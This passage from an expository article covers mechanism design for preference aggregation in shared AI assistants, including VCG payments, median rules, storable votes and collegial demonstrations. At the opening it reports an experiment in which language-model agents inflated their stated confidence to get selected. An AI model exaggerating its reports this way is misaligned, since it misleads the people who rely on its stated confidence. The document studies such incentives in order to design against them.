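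When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when nothing depended on their report. Rewarding accuracy as well cut the increase to 0.070. About half of the agents who could get selected by exaggerating still did so, because a small exaggeration reduces accuracy only slightly and can be enough to get them selected.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every report. Under the accuracy reward, reports still differed from the agents' own estimates by 0.325 on average. The difference fell to 0.014 when the platform also cancelled the benefit of selection and added a VCG-style charge. Cancelling the benefit alone reduced the difference to 0.007, but adding the charge lowered the share of agents who wrongly crossed the cut-off from 2.1 to 0.8 per cent. Most of the improvement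 therefore came from cancelling the benefit of selection, which the platform knew exactly. A household assistant can't cancel the benefit of a quiet night because it is still trying to find out how large that benefit is.

### Money as the measure, and where it goes

The proof assumes that utility is value minus payment. Departments with budgets come close to meeting this assumption. Families usually don't put prices on their wishes, and many people couldn't say what a wish is worth to them.

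*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) uses VCG payments to limit the gain from misreporting when people compare options instead of stating their costs. In its example, an electricity network asks households to run their heating or laundry at other times. Each household chooses between pairs of options, and the operator estimates its costs from these choices and uses the estimates to compute the payments. With *K* questions per household, the upper bound on the gain from misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

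But the answers alone don't reveal the monetary scale, since both options in a question carry the same payment. Landolt and colleagues get the scale by assuming they know how consistently a household answers when a given amount is at stake. A household that answers more erratically than they assume will appear to have less at stake.

The proof also requires each participant to have one fixed set of values, which may not hold if people send language-model agents to report for them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when an agent's preferences change with its prompt, any VCG payment scheme has some assignment of prompts under which the agent does better by lying than by reporting honestly.

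Giving the payments to the other housemates creates a new reason to misreport. If the other two split the light sleeper's 5 euros, they get 2.50 each. The second housemate could then gain by reporting 2.90 instead of 2. The robot would still stop, the light sleeper would pay 5.90, and the second housemate would receive 2.95. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if people may value the outcomes in any way, no strategyproof rule can always choose the outcome with the highest total value and also have payments that always add up to zero. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to using VCG payments among AI agents.

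A household could still get part of the money back. For example, the assistant could give each person a third of what it would have collected if that person hadn't taken part, an amount that person can't influence. The second housemate would then get 1 euro, the third 0.67 euros and the light sleeper nothing, so a third of the 5 euros would return to the household. But the assistant would sometimes need money from outside. If the true values were −6, +10 and +10, it would collect nothing and owe the two supporters 2 euros each. It is simplest to let an outsider keep the payments, but this shouldn't be the assistant's provider, who would then earn more when its users disagreed.

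### Goals that charges can't support

VCG payments rely on the assistant maximising a sum with one part per person. Sun and colleagues point out that these payments don't fit objectives that can't be split this way, such as protecting whoever is worst off. For some of these objectives, no payments can make the rule strategyproof.

Suppose the assistant picks the plan with the higher minimum value, and the second person values *a* at 3 and *b* at 2. If the first person values *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, the minimums are 1 and 2, so the assistant picks *b*. If the first person values *a* at 4 and *b* at 10, the minimums are 3 and 2, so it picks *a*. The first person's payment can depend on the plan but not on which of their reports led to it, since otherwise they would give whichever report was cheaper. They will be honest in the first case only if *b* costs at most 1 more than *a*, and in the second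 only if *b* costs at least 6 more, so no prices make them honest in both.

The general test for whether payments can remove the gain from misreporting is *cycle monotonicity*, a condition on what a person would gain or lose by moving through any loop of possible reports. In its simplest form, a changed report may move the decision from *a* to *b* only if the person's value for *b* has not fallen relative to *a*. The worst-off rule does the opposite here by taking *b* away from the person who wants it more.

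Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 that, with at least three possible outcomes, no element of chance and no restriction on how people may value the outcomes, the only strategyproof rules with payments are *affine maximisers*. Such a rule chooses the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of the reported values plus a fixed bonus for that outcome. The penalty for departing from the original model is a negative bonus of this kind.

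An affine maximiser still lets a designer protect someone known in advance to be vulnerable by giving them more weight, though it can't do the same for whoever turns out to be worst off. A bonus for shutdown would also reduce the charge for stopping the assistant. If stopping the robot carries a bonus of 3, the light sleeper's charge drops from 5 to 2, because without the light sleeper, keeping the robot would now win by only 2. But the household then loses the robot whenever the robot's total value to the household is positive but below 3.

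Roberts' theorem has the same kind of exceptions as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof but is not an affine maximiser. Restrictions on people's values can also allow other strategyproof rules.

Repeated decisions cause a different problem because a report given today may also affect what the assistant does tomorrow. Suppose the second housemate claims +10, pays 3, and the assistant then runs the robot every night without asking or charging again. By the second night, the benefit to that housemate has covered the payment. The *dynamic pivot mechanism*, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010, charges people in each period for the loss they cause the others, now and later. Its guarantee is weaker, because honesty is best only if the others are honest too.

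Landolt and colleagues also have a version for repeated decisions, in which the operator alternates between asking questions and using the answers. The total error over *T* rounds grows roughly like T^(2/3), so the average error per round shrinks by a factor of about ten over a thousand rounds. An assistant that plans meals every day might reach a thousand rounds, but one that plans a yearly holiday won't.

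### Payments that stay in the group

Fickinger and colleagues name two payment rules that could keep principals honest, VCG and the *expected-externality mechanism*. Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed the second in the 1970s. It charges each person for the average loss their report would cause the others, given what the others are likely to want, rather than the actual loss. Each person's charge then depends only on their own report, so the others can keep the money because they can't influence the amount.

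Suppose the light sleeper now lives with only one other person. The light sleeper's value for the robot is equally likely to be −6 or −1, and the other person's is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The robot should run unless the values are −6 and 2.

- If the other person reports 8 instead of 2, the robot also runs when the light sleeper's value is −6. That is the case half the time, so the report costs the light sleeper 3 on average, and the other person pays them 3.
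- If the light sleeper reports −6 instead of −1, the robot stops when the other person's value is 2. This costs the other person 1 on average, and the light sleeper pays them 1.

Reporting 8 costs 3, reporting −6 costs 1, and reports of 2 and −1 are free. Before paying, someone who values the robot at 8 gains 4 on average by saying so, while someone who values it at 2 would gain only 1 by claiming 8. A light sleeper at −6 gains 3 by saying so, while one at −1 would gain only 0.50 by claiming −6. Both people therefore do best by reporting honestly, and all the money stays in the household.

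However, honest reporting is best for each person only on average, and only if the other is honest too. Suppose the other person values the robot at 8 and finds out that the light sleeper's value is −1. The robot will run whether this person reports 8 or 2, so reporting 2 is better because it saves the 3 euros. People who live together often know this much about each other. The assistant also has to know the probabilities in advance, which VCG payments don't require.

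A rule of this weaker kind may have other equilibria in which several people lie because they expect the others to lie. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that payments can remove these equilibria if each person's values are private and independent of everyone else's. The designer adds payments that average zero for each person when the others are honest, then makes them large enough to eliminate every equilibrium with lies. Increasing the payments can unbalance the budget in individual cases, so the rule may lose the budget balance that made the expected-externality mechanism attractive. People must also be able to afford large payments.

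The mechanism becomes quite simple for very large groups. Goeree and Zhang (2012), in *Electoral Design*, let people buy votes for one of two proposals at a cost that grows with the square of the number they buy. Everyone also receives the average of what the others paid. Since each further vote costs more than the last, a person who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. *One Man, One Bid* derives this rule as the limit of the expected-externality mechanism for large electorates. The budget balances, and the decision approaches the best possible one as the group grows. However, a household that shares an assistant is far smaller than the groups this limit describes.

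### Whether people tell the truth

The *pivotal mechanism* is the VCG payment for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to run the robot. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested it on groups of five or ten people. Each person had a positive or negative value for a project and reported a value to the mechanism. According to the review in Healy (2005), *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, only ten per cent of the reports were truthful, and thirteen of the twenty participants never reported their true value. The misreporting cost much more than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected, and they couldn't explain it.

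Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, found a likely reason. About 16 per cent of reports were truthful when they explained only the rule, compared with 47 per cent when they also handed out a table of payoffs. They point out that in any particular situation, some false report does just as well as the truth.

In the robot example, if the others report −6 and +3, any report below 3 from the second housemate leads to the same decision and no payment. Someone who reports −10 one evening and loses nothing can't learn from this that +2 would have been safer.

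Healy describes a later experiment by Cason and colleagues that fits this explanation. With two players, only half of the pairs were honest under the pivotal mechanism. When the decision was about an amount on a continuous scale, so that any false report lowered the player's payoff, 81 per cent of reports were truthful. In Healy's own experiment, which also used a continuous scale, half of the decisions were honest, and the rest clustered around reports that earned the same payoff as honesty. VCG payments were the most efficient of the five mechanisms tested.

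These results suggest that an assistant might get more honest answers if it decided how many hours the robot should run, not just whether to run it. It could also show people what each report would bring them for every possible total of the others' reports. Kawagoe and Mori's table did something similar for people, and Zhou and colleagues' tool did so for AI agents.

Charges also have to compete with simply asking for voluntary contributions. In *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) gave two players 20 units of money each and a joint project that cost 20. The project was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other, and both knew these values. Under the pivotal mechanism, they share the cost equally, so an honest first player ends up with 19, less than at the start. The second player also pays a charge of 1, which nobody receives.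 Under voluntary contributions, each player offers an amount, and the project goes ahead if the offers cover the cost.

In the 2018 draft, the pivotal mechanism led to the right decision more often. In the published version, that difference is no longer significant, and voluntary contributions produce higher total payoffs and do better at leaving nobody worse off than before.

Some of the false reports in this experiment may have been favours. If the first player claims 10 or more instead of 9, their own payoff stays the same, but the second player no longer pays the charge. The two colluding housemates do each other the same favour, but theirs leaves the light sleeper worse off.

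## Decision rules that resist misreporting without payments

Many groups that share an assistant won't want it to charge them. The assistant can still make lying useless by limiting how far any one report can move the outcome.

Suppose five colleagues share an office, and an assistant sets the temperature. Their favourites are 18, 19, 21, 22 and 25 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. The average and the median are both 21. If the assistant uses the average, the colleague who wants 25 can report 45 and raise the average to 25. If the assistant uses the median, a report of 45 changes nothing, because 21 is still the middle number.

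The other four reports are 18, 19, 21 and 22. Any report above 21 from this colleague leads to 21, any report below 19 leads to 19, and a report in between leads to that temperature. An honest 25 therefore already gets the colleague 21, the closest available temperature to 25. Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a general result of this kind from Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when honesty gets each person their favourite outcome from a menu that only the other people's reports determine. Averaging fails this condition because the colleague's menu contains every temperature, but an honest 25 leads to 21.

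The median ignores how much people suffer. If each degree away from their preferred temperature bothers everyone equally, 21 gives the lowest total discomfort. But if the colleague who wants 25 is ill and minds each degree ten times as much as the others do, 25 gives the lowest total, while the median is still 21.

### Several features at once

Most decisions involve more than one number. An assistant that describes tastes by weights on features, as in the holiday example, could take the median weight for each feature separately and choose the plan that is best for those medians. Plan *a* again has half a holiday of beach and half of museums, and plan *b* has three quarters of beach and no museums. Three people now share the assistant:

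| | Weight on beach | Weight on museums | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third person | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Median weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With honest reports, the assistant chooses *a*. If the first person claims not to care about museums, the median weight on museums drops to 0 and *a* is worth only 0.30 at the median weights, so the assistant chooses *b*. The first person gains 0.05 and the group loses 0.30.

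This person likes museums but still gains by denying it, because the two plans bundle museums with less time on the beach. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such bundles by assuming that the feature levels the assistant can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so that every level of one feature is available with every level of the others. The best choice for any set of weights then puts every feature with a positive weight at its maximum and every feature with a negative weight at its minimum.

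Only the sign of each median now matters, and with an odd number of people that sign is positive when a majority likes the feature. The assistant therefore holds a separate yes-or-no vote on each feature. Someone who likes museums can't gain by denying it, since the false report may remove the museums and can't add any beach.

The assumption also explains why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the method. A box restricts how people can rank the outcomes, much as the gardener's six separate blocks did. In the proof of the 1/*k* bound, by contrast, every action has a feature of its own, so choosing one action means giving up all the others' features, and the feature levels don't form a box.

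How realistic this is depends on the task. A writing assistant can combine any level of detail with any tone, formal or chatty, but on a trip of fixed length, more days on the beach leave fewer for museums.

### Estimating the weights

An assistant that learns from comparisons doesn't see anyone's weights and has to estimate them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for this is the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a person's answers most probable. It works in four steps:

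1. For each person, find the MLE from that person's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a *confidence set*, a region that very probably contains the weights behind the answers.
3. Take the median of each feature's weights for every combination of weights that the confidence sets allow. The result is a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

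Suppose the only feature is how formal an assistant's emails are, from −1 (chatty) to +1 (formal). The estimates for three people are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, each with a margin of 0.2 either way. The median could then be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. A formal style would do harm if the median were −0.1, and a chatty style would if the median were 0.3, so the assistant stays at 0. If the second person answers more questions and their margin shrinks to 0.05, the median must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, and the assistant writes formally.

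If the assistant knew everyone's weights exactly, this method would be strategyproof. It would remain so if only the other people's weights were uncertain. But when the assistant must estimate a person's own weights as well, an error can push a median to the wrong side of zero, and a false report might happen to correct it. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore prove a limit on the gain from lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, person *i* gains at most

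C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of people, *n* the number of comparisons each person answers, and C a constant. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit, apart from changes in κᵢ.

The factor κᵢ is large if the comparisons shown to person *i* reveal little about some of the policies the assistant could adopt. The data must cover all of these policies because a liar might steer the assistant towards any of them, whereas ordinary guarantees for learning from human feedback need good data only about the best policy. People can't make κᵢ larger by lying, because it depends on the comparisons they are shown and not on their answers.

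A second bound concerns the welfare lost compared with the best policy, measured as an average per person. If everyone is honest, the loss is at most

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · κ* · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the data cover the best policy. The same bound holds if people use any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the group grows. The second comes from estimation and grows with the group. To keep the second term constant, a group twice as large needs about four times as many comparisons from each person, or eight times as many in total. Even if everyone has identical tastes, the factor *k* remains.

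These bounds are weaker than they look, for two reasons. The constant C grows exponentially with the largest reward a person can attach to an option, so a household can't use the formulas to work out how many questions it would have to answer. The proof also assumes that the median approaches the average as more people join, which is true if tastes are spread symmetrically. But if 60 per cent of people value a feature at +1 and 40 per cent at −4, the average is −1, so the assistant should avoid the feature, yet the median stays at +1 however many people it asks.

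### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the box by letting people vote on each two-answer query instead of on each feature. They measure what a model does for people by its *impact*. For each query, they multiply the difference between the two answers' features by p − 1/2, where p is the probability that the model gives the first answer. The impact is the average of these products over all the queries that users will ask.

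Take two equally common queries about emails, with warmth and brevity as the features. In the first, answer one is warmer by 2 and equally brief, and the model gives it 90 per cent of the time. In the second, answer one is warmer by 1 but less brief by 2, and the model gives it 30 per cent of the time. The impact is

½ · [0.4 · (2, 0) − 0.2 · (1, −2)] = (0.3, 0.2).

A person's welfare is their weights multiplied by this impact. Someone who cares only about warmth gets 0.3, and someone who cares only about brevity gets 0.2. A person with the weights (−1, 1), who dislikes warmth and likes brevity, gets −0.1, which means they would have been better off if the model had chosen every answer by coin toss.

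Doubling a model's impact doubles everyone's gain or loss, whereas its parameters affect welfare in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single set of parameters can produce, or approximate as closely as desired, any impact the model could have by answering each query independently. A designer can therefore choose the impact first and then find the parameters.

The designer can settle each query by a separate vote. A false vote then only makes the answer the voter doesn't want more likely, and it gains the voter nothing on other queries. The designer can use majority voting, or draw a person at random for each query and give the answer that person prefers, which is called *random dictatorship*.

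Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a company can build such a lottery into one model, instead of training one model per person and drawing among them. The model's own randomness replaces the draw, and each person's expected welfare is the same as under the lottery. If the required impact lies on the edge of what is possible, one model can only approximate it. The company must fix the lottery's probabilities before anyone reports, but people can safely answer honestly without knowing them.

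### What the lottery costs

A random dictatorship can do worse than a coin toss at choosing the better answer. Suppose that on a single query one person values the first answer at 10 more than the second, and nine people each value the second at 1 more than the first. The first answer is better by 1 in total, but a random dictatorship chooses it only one time in ten.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion, the ratio between the best welfare and the lottery's welfare, has no upper limit. When values are measured against a coin toss, the people who aren't drawn can end up below zero and cancel the drawn person's gain. If values were never negative, the lottery would guarantee at least 1/*k* of the best welfare, because each of *k* people has a 1/*k* chance of being drawn and then does at least as well as under the best joint decision.

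The lottery did better on real choices. The researchers fitted weights to the four datasets mentioned earlier. The trolley problems come from the Moral Machine experiment, and the choices between language-model answers come from the Community Alignment dataset, with 2,387 annotators. The table shows what share of the best possible gain over a coin toss the lottery lost. It also shows the average gap between majority and minority, where 60 points means a split of 80 to 20.

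| Dataset | Gain lost | Gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss grows as people disagree more. Wojtowicz and colleagues call these losses limited, which is fair compared with the worst case, but a household might not consider a loss of two fifths small. Much of that loss may come from the lottery, the only rule the researchers measured, rather than from strategyproofness. When people split 80 to 20, a random draw follows the minority one time in five, whereas a majority vote never does and is just as strategyproof. A majority vote would also lose nothing if everyone felt equally strongly.

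The highest figure is the least certain. In a check on 200 Moral Machine participants, the fitted weights predicted only 60 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back, and the resulting probabilities were less accurate than predicting 50–50 every time. Errors in the weights can make people seem to disagree more than they do. The food data are limited because they come from only 19 people.

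One advantage of the lottery is that it spread welfare more evenly than the model with the highest total welfare when people's choices were consistent. Some people still ended up worse off than under a coin toss. A designer can prevent that by setting a floor under everyone's welfare, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the best model above the floor. But their solution gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. If that weight depends on what people report, they can gain by appearing worse off than they are, as in the earlier example with the egalitarian assistant.

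### Is ordinary preference training already strategyproof?

Ordinary RLHF, which pools people's comparisons, resembles this lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the company trains on the same mix of queries that users later ask, the trained model gives everyone the same expected welfare as a procedure that picks a person at random for each query and copies their answer. If people always choose the answer they prefer, this procedure is a form of voting on each query, so ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof.

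Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, showed that people can manipulate training on human comparisons, as in the example of the two holidaymakers. The results are compatible because the two groups of researchers allowed different kinds of lies.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, people's answers are noisy, and a liar can change how often they give each answer. Suppose one of ten people honestly favours a formal email 70 per cent of the time. If this person picks the formal email every time, overstating the strength of a real preference, the pooled model in Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis writes formally 3 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this noisy setting, a person always gains by answering more consistently than they honestly would, and that there is always a slightly more consistent report that gains them even more.

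People who always choose the answer they prefer cannot exaggerate any further. They can misreport only by choosing the answer they don't want, which harms them. The strategyproof case is therefore the one in which everyone already answers as an exaggerator would, so the training can no longer tell strong preferences from weak ones. The same information was lost when the housemates all reported the maximum of 10.

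Wojtowicz and colleagues' result also depends on how the company uses the model. In their setting, users later ask the model to choose between A and C, so people who falsely ranked C above A suffer when it picks C. In the earlier Borda example, two people told the same lie and made B win, because the assistant picked one overall winner and their answer about A and C also counted against A in the comparison with B. The result therefore doesn't cover an assistant that compares many possible answers and always gives the one with the highest score.

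### Rationing strong claims

Medians and votes on single queries stop people from exaggerating because they ignore how strongly each person feels. When a group makes many decisions, the assistant can consider how strongly people feel without charging money, by limiting how often each person may claim to care a lot.

Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed a simple voting rule for committees such as the governing council of the European Central Bank. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can use it or save it for later. A member who saves the first vote can cast two at the second meeting.

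Suppose two housemates decide on each of two evenings whether to run the cleaning robot. Each may want it on or off, and how much they care is drawn independently each evening, evenly between 0 and 1. Whatever the other does, each does best on the first evening to vote if they care more than 0.5, the average, and otherwise to save the vote. On the second evening, both use all the votes they have. By Casella's formulas, storable votes achieve about 84 per cent of the best possible gain over a coin toss, compared with 75 per cent for ordinary voting.

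Casella proves that two voters always gain from storable votes on average, over any number of meetings, but larger groups may not. With two meetings and evenly spread preference strengths, every group size gains except three and five. Problems arise in a group of three when only one person has saved a vote. At the last meeting, that person's two votes can force a tie against the other two people, even if the saver hardly cares about the decision. Longer series of decisions help, and so do preferences that are usually mild and only occasionally strong.

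People also seem able to use storable votes. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), participants didn't find the equilibrium strategies, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and the outcomes were nearly as efficient as the theory predicts. Under the pivotal mechanism, by contrast, many people misreported for no gain. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied an even simpler version, in which everyone has an ordinary vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to add to one of them.

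*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposes rationing reports instead of votes. In its example, two people face yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" is worth −2, −1, 1 or 2 to each of them, with equal probability. If the assistant asked about a single question and added up the answers, both would claim a 2 or a −2. The best it could do is hold a vote and toss a coin when they disagree, which achieves six sevenths of the best possible gain.

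With four such questions, the assistant can require each person to use each of the four values exactly once. It then decides every question as if the reports were true. Someone whose true values are 2, 1, −1 and −2 has no reason to swap the 2 and the 1, since that would only help them win the question they care less about.

A person's values won't always fit the ration. Suppose Anna's are 2, 2, 1 and −1. She could fit the ration with a single lie, by reporting one of the 2s as −2. But she does better to report 2, 1, −1 and −2, which keeps her questions in order of value even though three of the reports are false. If Ben is equally likely to report any of the four allowed values on each question, the "yes" decisions are worth 3.25 to her on average with the ordered reports and 2.25 with the single lie.

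Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of questions grows, such forced lies become rare and the decisions approach the best ones. Their original limit on the number of lies was too strict. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosens it and confirms that the share of lies still approaches zero.

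The result is stronger than it may seem. With enough questions, a person who is as truthful as the ration allows gets close to the intended welfare whatever the others do. People who collude can gain almost nothing, unlike the two housemates who escaped the VCG charge by both overstating. But the result also has demanding conditions:

- The designer must know how often each person has each value. If the light sleeper minds the robot at −6 every night, a ration based on an average housemate forces them to pretend on most nights that they don't. A ration made for light sleepers would solve this, but then everyone could gain by passing for one.
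- The questions must be of the same kind and independent, and their values must add up. An assistant that books a hotel and then a restaurant nearby breaks this condition.
- People report on all the questions at once, so they must already know what they want on each.
- For any fixed number of questions, honesty within the ration is an equilibrium and not a dominant strategy. If Anna can guess on which evenings Ben will use his strong claims, she can save hers for the others.

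Storable votes don't require the third condition, because people learn what each decision is worth to them as it comes up. Neither method much helps someone who cares more than everyone else about every decision, since both give each person a limited amount of influence to divide among the decisions.

### The Alignment Game

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that sounds better than any of these. Without payments or rations, truthful reporting is weakly dominant for two parties who shape a model together, so neither can ever gain by lying.

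The parties are the Owner, which develops the model, and the Public, which uses it. The Owner selects some of the model's outputs, favouring those it likes, and trains the next version on them. The Public then keeps and shares the outputs it likes from the new version, and these join the data for the next round. In the theorem, each party's success depends only on what the model produces in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

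Other theorems in the paper describe that limit. If some outputs are favourites of both parties, the model ends up producing only those. If not, it ends up producing whichever of the Owner's favourites the Public likes best. Either way, the Owner is in effect a dictator and the Public only breaks ties among the Owner's favourites, as in Gibbard's exception, where Ben has a say only when Anna is indifferent. Neither party has a reason to lie, because the Owner always gets a favourite and the Public can't get a better outcome by lying.

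The theorem also assumes that tastes never change and that each new version reproduces the selected data perfectly. More importantly, it assumes that both parties care only about the limit. Suppose a model produces two kinds of output equally often, and the Owner values one kind at 1 more than the other. If the Owner compares outputs two at a time, one round of honest selection raises its favourite's share from 50 to 62 per cent. If it selects as if the difference were 2, the share rises to 69 per cent. The share reaches 100 per cent in the limit either way, so exaggerating gains nothing in the long run, but an Owner who cares about next month's model would exaggerate.

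The Public is also a single player with one set of preferences. Users who disagree about what the model should do would have to settle their disagreement before the game begins, and they could misreport to one another while doing so.

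## Learning from actions that cost the principal something

Unlike a false rating, a false demonstration can cost a person something, since a gardener who ignores the lawn to influence a robot is left with long grass. Fickinger and colleagues build a remedy on this in their second paper. They call a way of learning people's preferences *collegial* if people earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions and leave only the rest to the assistant. Principal *i* then chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

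β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

Rᵢ is the person's true reward. The first term is the reward they get from their own demonstration, and the second is the reward they expect from the assistant after it has seen everyone's demonstrations. β is the weight on the first term relative to the second. If β = 0, a demonstration serves only as a vote on what the assistant does, and Gibbard's theorem applies.

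The value of β depends on the situation as well as the person. Fickinger and colleagues explain in their first paper that the demonstration phase counts more when people demonstrate more often, and less when the robot acts more often afterwards. If every run of the task is worth the same, β is 10 for someone who demonstrates ten times before the robot acts once, and 1/52 for someone who demonstrates once before the robot does the task every week for a year.

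### How large β has to be

Suppose that any demonstration other than a person's best one costs them at least *d*, and that the assistant's behaviour can be worth anything from 0 to *B* to them. A false demonstration then loses at least β*d* in the first term and gains at most *B* in the second. If β is greater than *B*/*d*, lying never pays, whatever the others do and however the assistant uses the demonstrations. (Someone with two equally good favourites can still choose between them strategically, at no cost, so the claim needs each person to have a single best demonstration.)

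Fickinger and colleagues state the result for whole-number rewards of at most M per step, and they put the threshold at β > M. But over *T* steps, the assistant's behaviour can be worth up to *T* × M, so the argument above gives β > *T* × M instead.

A small example shows that β > M isn't enough. Three people each demonstrate an hour of gardening, divided into ten blocks. The robot repeats the most common demonstration and breaks ties at random. The first person gets 1 for each block on the vegetables and 0 for each block on the lawn, so M = 1. Let β = 2. The second person shows nine blocks of vegetables and one of lawn, and the third shows ten of lawn.

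| First person's demonstration | Own hour, times β | Robot's hour, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten blocks of vegetables (honest) | 20 | 6.3 | 26.3 |
| Nine of vegetables, one of lawn | 18 | 9 | 27 |

The honest demonstration leads to a three-way tie, while copying the second person settles the vote. Lying is therefore better, even though β is twice M. If the other two had both shown ten blocks of lawn, the robot would have done that anyway, and honesty would have been better. So the best demonstration depends on what the others do. The published bound is right for single-step tasks, or if M limits the reward for the whole trajectory.

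For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the paper's bound is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward for a step and their next highest. This bound also needs the factor *T*, and γ should measure the gap between whole demonstrations, which can be smaller than the gap between single steps.

Both bounds assume there is a smallest possible lie. Suppose the robot averages the demonstrations of the two gardeners from earlier, one of whom wants 40 minutes on the vegetables while the other demonstrates 20. If the first gardener's discomfort grows with the square of their demonstration's distance from 40, their best demonstration overshoots by 20/(4β + 1) minutes. That is 20 minutes at β = 0, 4 minutes at β = 1 and about 12 seconds at β = 25. The overshoot never reaches zero, because a slight exaggeration causes almost no discomfort and still moves the average a little.

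The proof covers every mechanism, even a robot that does the opposite of what people show it, because at such a high β the smallest flaw in a person's own work outweighs everything the robot could do for them. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the robot's help matters little compared with the person's own work.

### What a smaller β achieves

Fickinger and colleagues also varied β on a simulated grid with one demonstrator who was always honest and one who was strategic. Once β passed about 100, the strategic demonstrator did best by being honest, and the total welfare from the robot's path rose significantly.

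The figure of 100 depends on how the solver scales its penalty, so it is a poor guide to how collegial a real task would have to be. It doesn't mean that people need to demonstrate a hundred times for every robot run. The solver weighs the demonstrator's own reward against the squared distance from the feature count they are aiming for, so missing the target by 10 already brings a penalty of 100.

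The voting result is easier to interpret. It concerns the earlier vote among three people and three options, except that people now vote by demonstrating an option. Call a person's utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from best to worst. When an honest vote would produce a three-way tie, the only case where lying can help, honesty brings β·u₁ + 1/3 and switching to the second choice brings β·u₂ + u₂. So lying pays if

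u₂ − 1/3 > β(u₁ − u₂).

The left side is what the person gains from the robot's choice, and the right side is what they lose by giving a false demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues report that the condition holds for a third of all possible utilities at β = 0 and for a ninth at β = 1. In general the share is 1/(3 + 6β), which shrinks quickly as β grows but never reaches zero, because some people always like their first and second choices almost equally.

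The first paper states the result differently. According to its theorem, people could manipulate 1/9 of all utilities by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating it, which would leave 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 open to manipulation. The calculation above supports the second paper, since demonstrating removes 2/9 and leaves 1/9. The first paper's wording would be right for β = 1/4, but that paper also gives the demonstration and the robot's action equal weight, so it probably contains a slip.

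### Taking turns at the controls

The first paper also studies a *bandit apprentice game*, named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In each round, the assistant either picks an option itself or lets one of the principals pick. Principals know what each option is worth to them, but the assistant sees only what they choose.

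Suppose a family's assistant lets each member choose the restaurant *T* times and then makes one choice for everybody. One member values their favourite at 0.5 and their second choice at 0.4. They give up at least 0.1 with every false choice, and the assistant's single choice is worth at most 0.5 to them, so making more than five false choices can't leave them better off. The share of turns on which they could gain by lying therefore shrinks as *T* grows.

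If the assistant counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote, they have to lie on at least half their turns to change it. With more than ten turns, that costs more than it could bring. Fickinger and colleagues' general condition is

*T* > 2C/ε,

where C is an upper limit on anyone's utility for an option and ε is the smallest gap between a favourite and the next best option. The assistant can then hold a plurality vote among any number of options, without a dictator and without giving anyone a reason to lie.

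However, this argument assumes that people don't react to each other's choices. In the paper's model, what each person picks on their turns affects everyone. Take again the two people who value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). If both always pick their favourite, each gets 0.6 on their own turns and 0 on the other's, an average of 0.3. If both always pick the middle option, each gets 0.4 on every turn. So if the second person picks the middle option only as long as the first does too, the first does better by continuing to pick it than by honestly picking their favourite. The theorem holds only if people can't see each other's turns, or if they care only about their own turns and the final choice.

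In this case the dishonesty would help the assistant, because the middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others.

### Why honest favourites aren't enough

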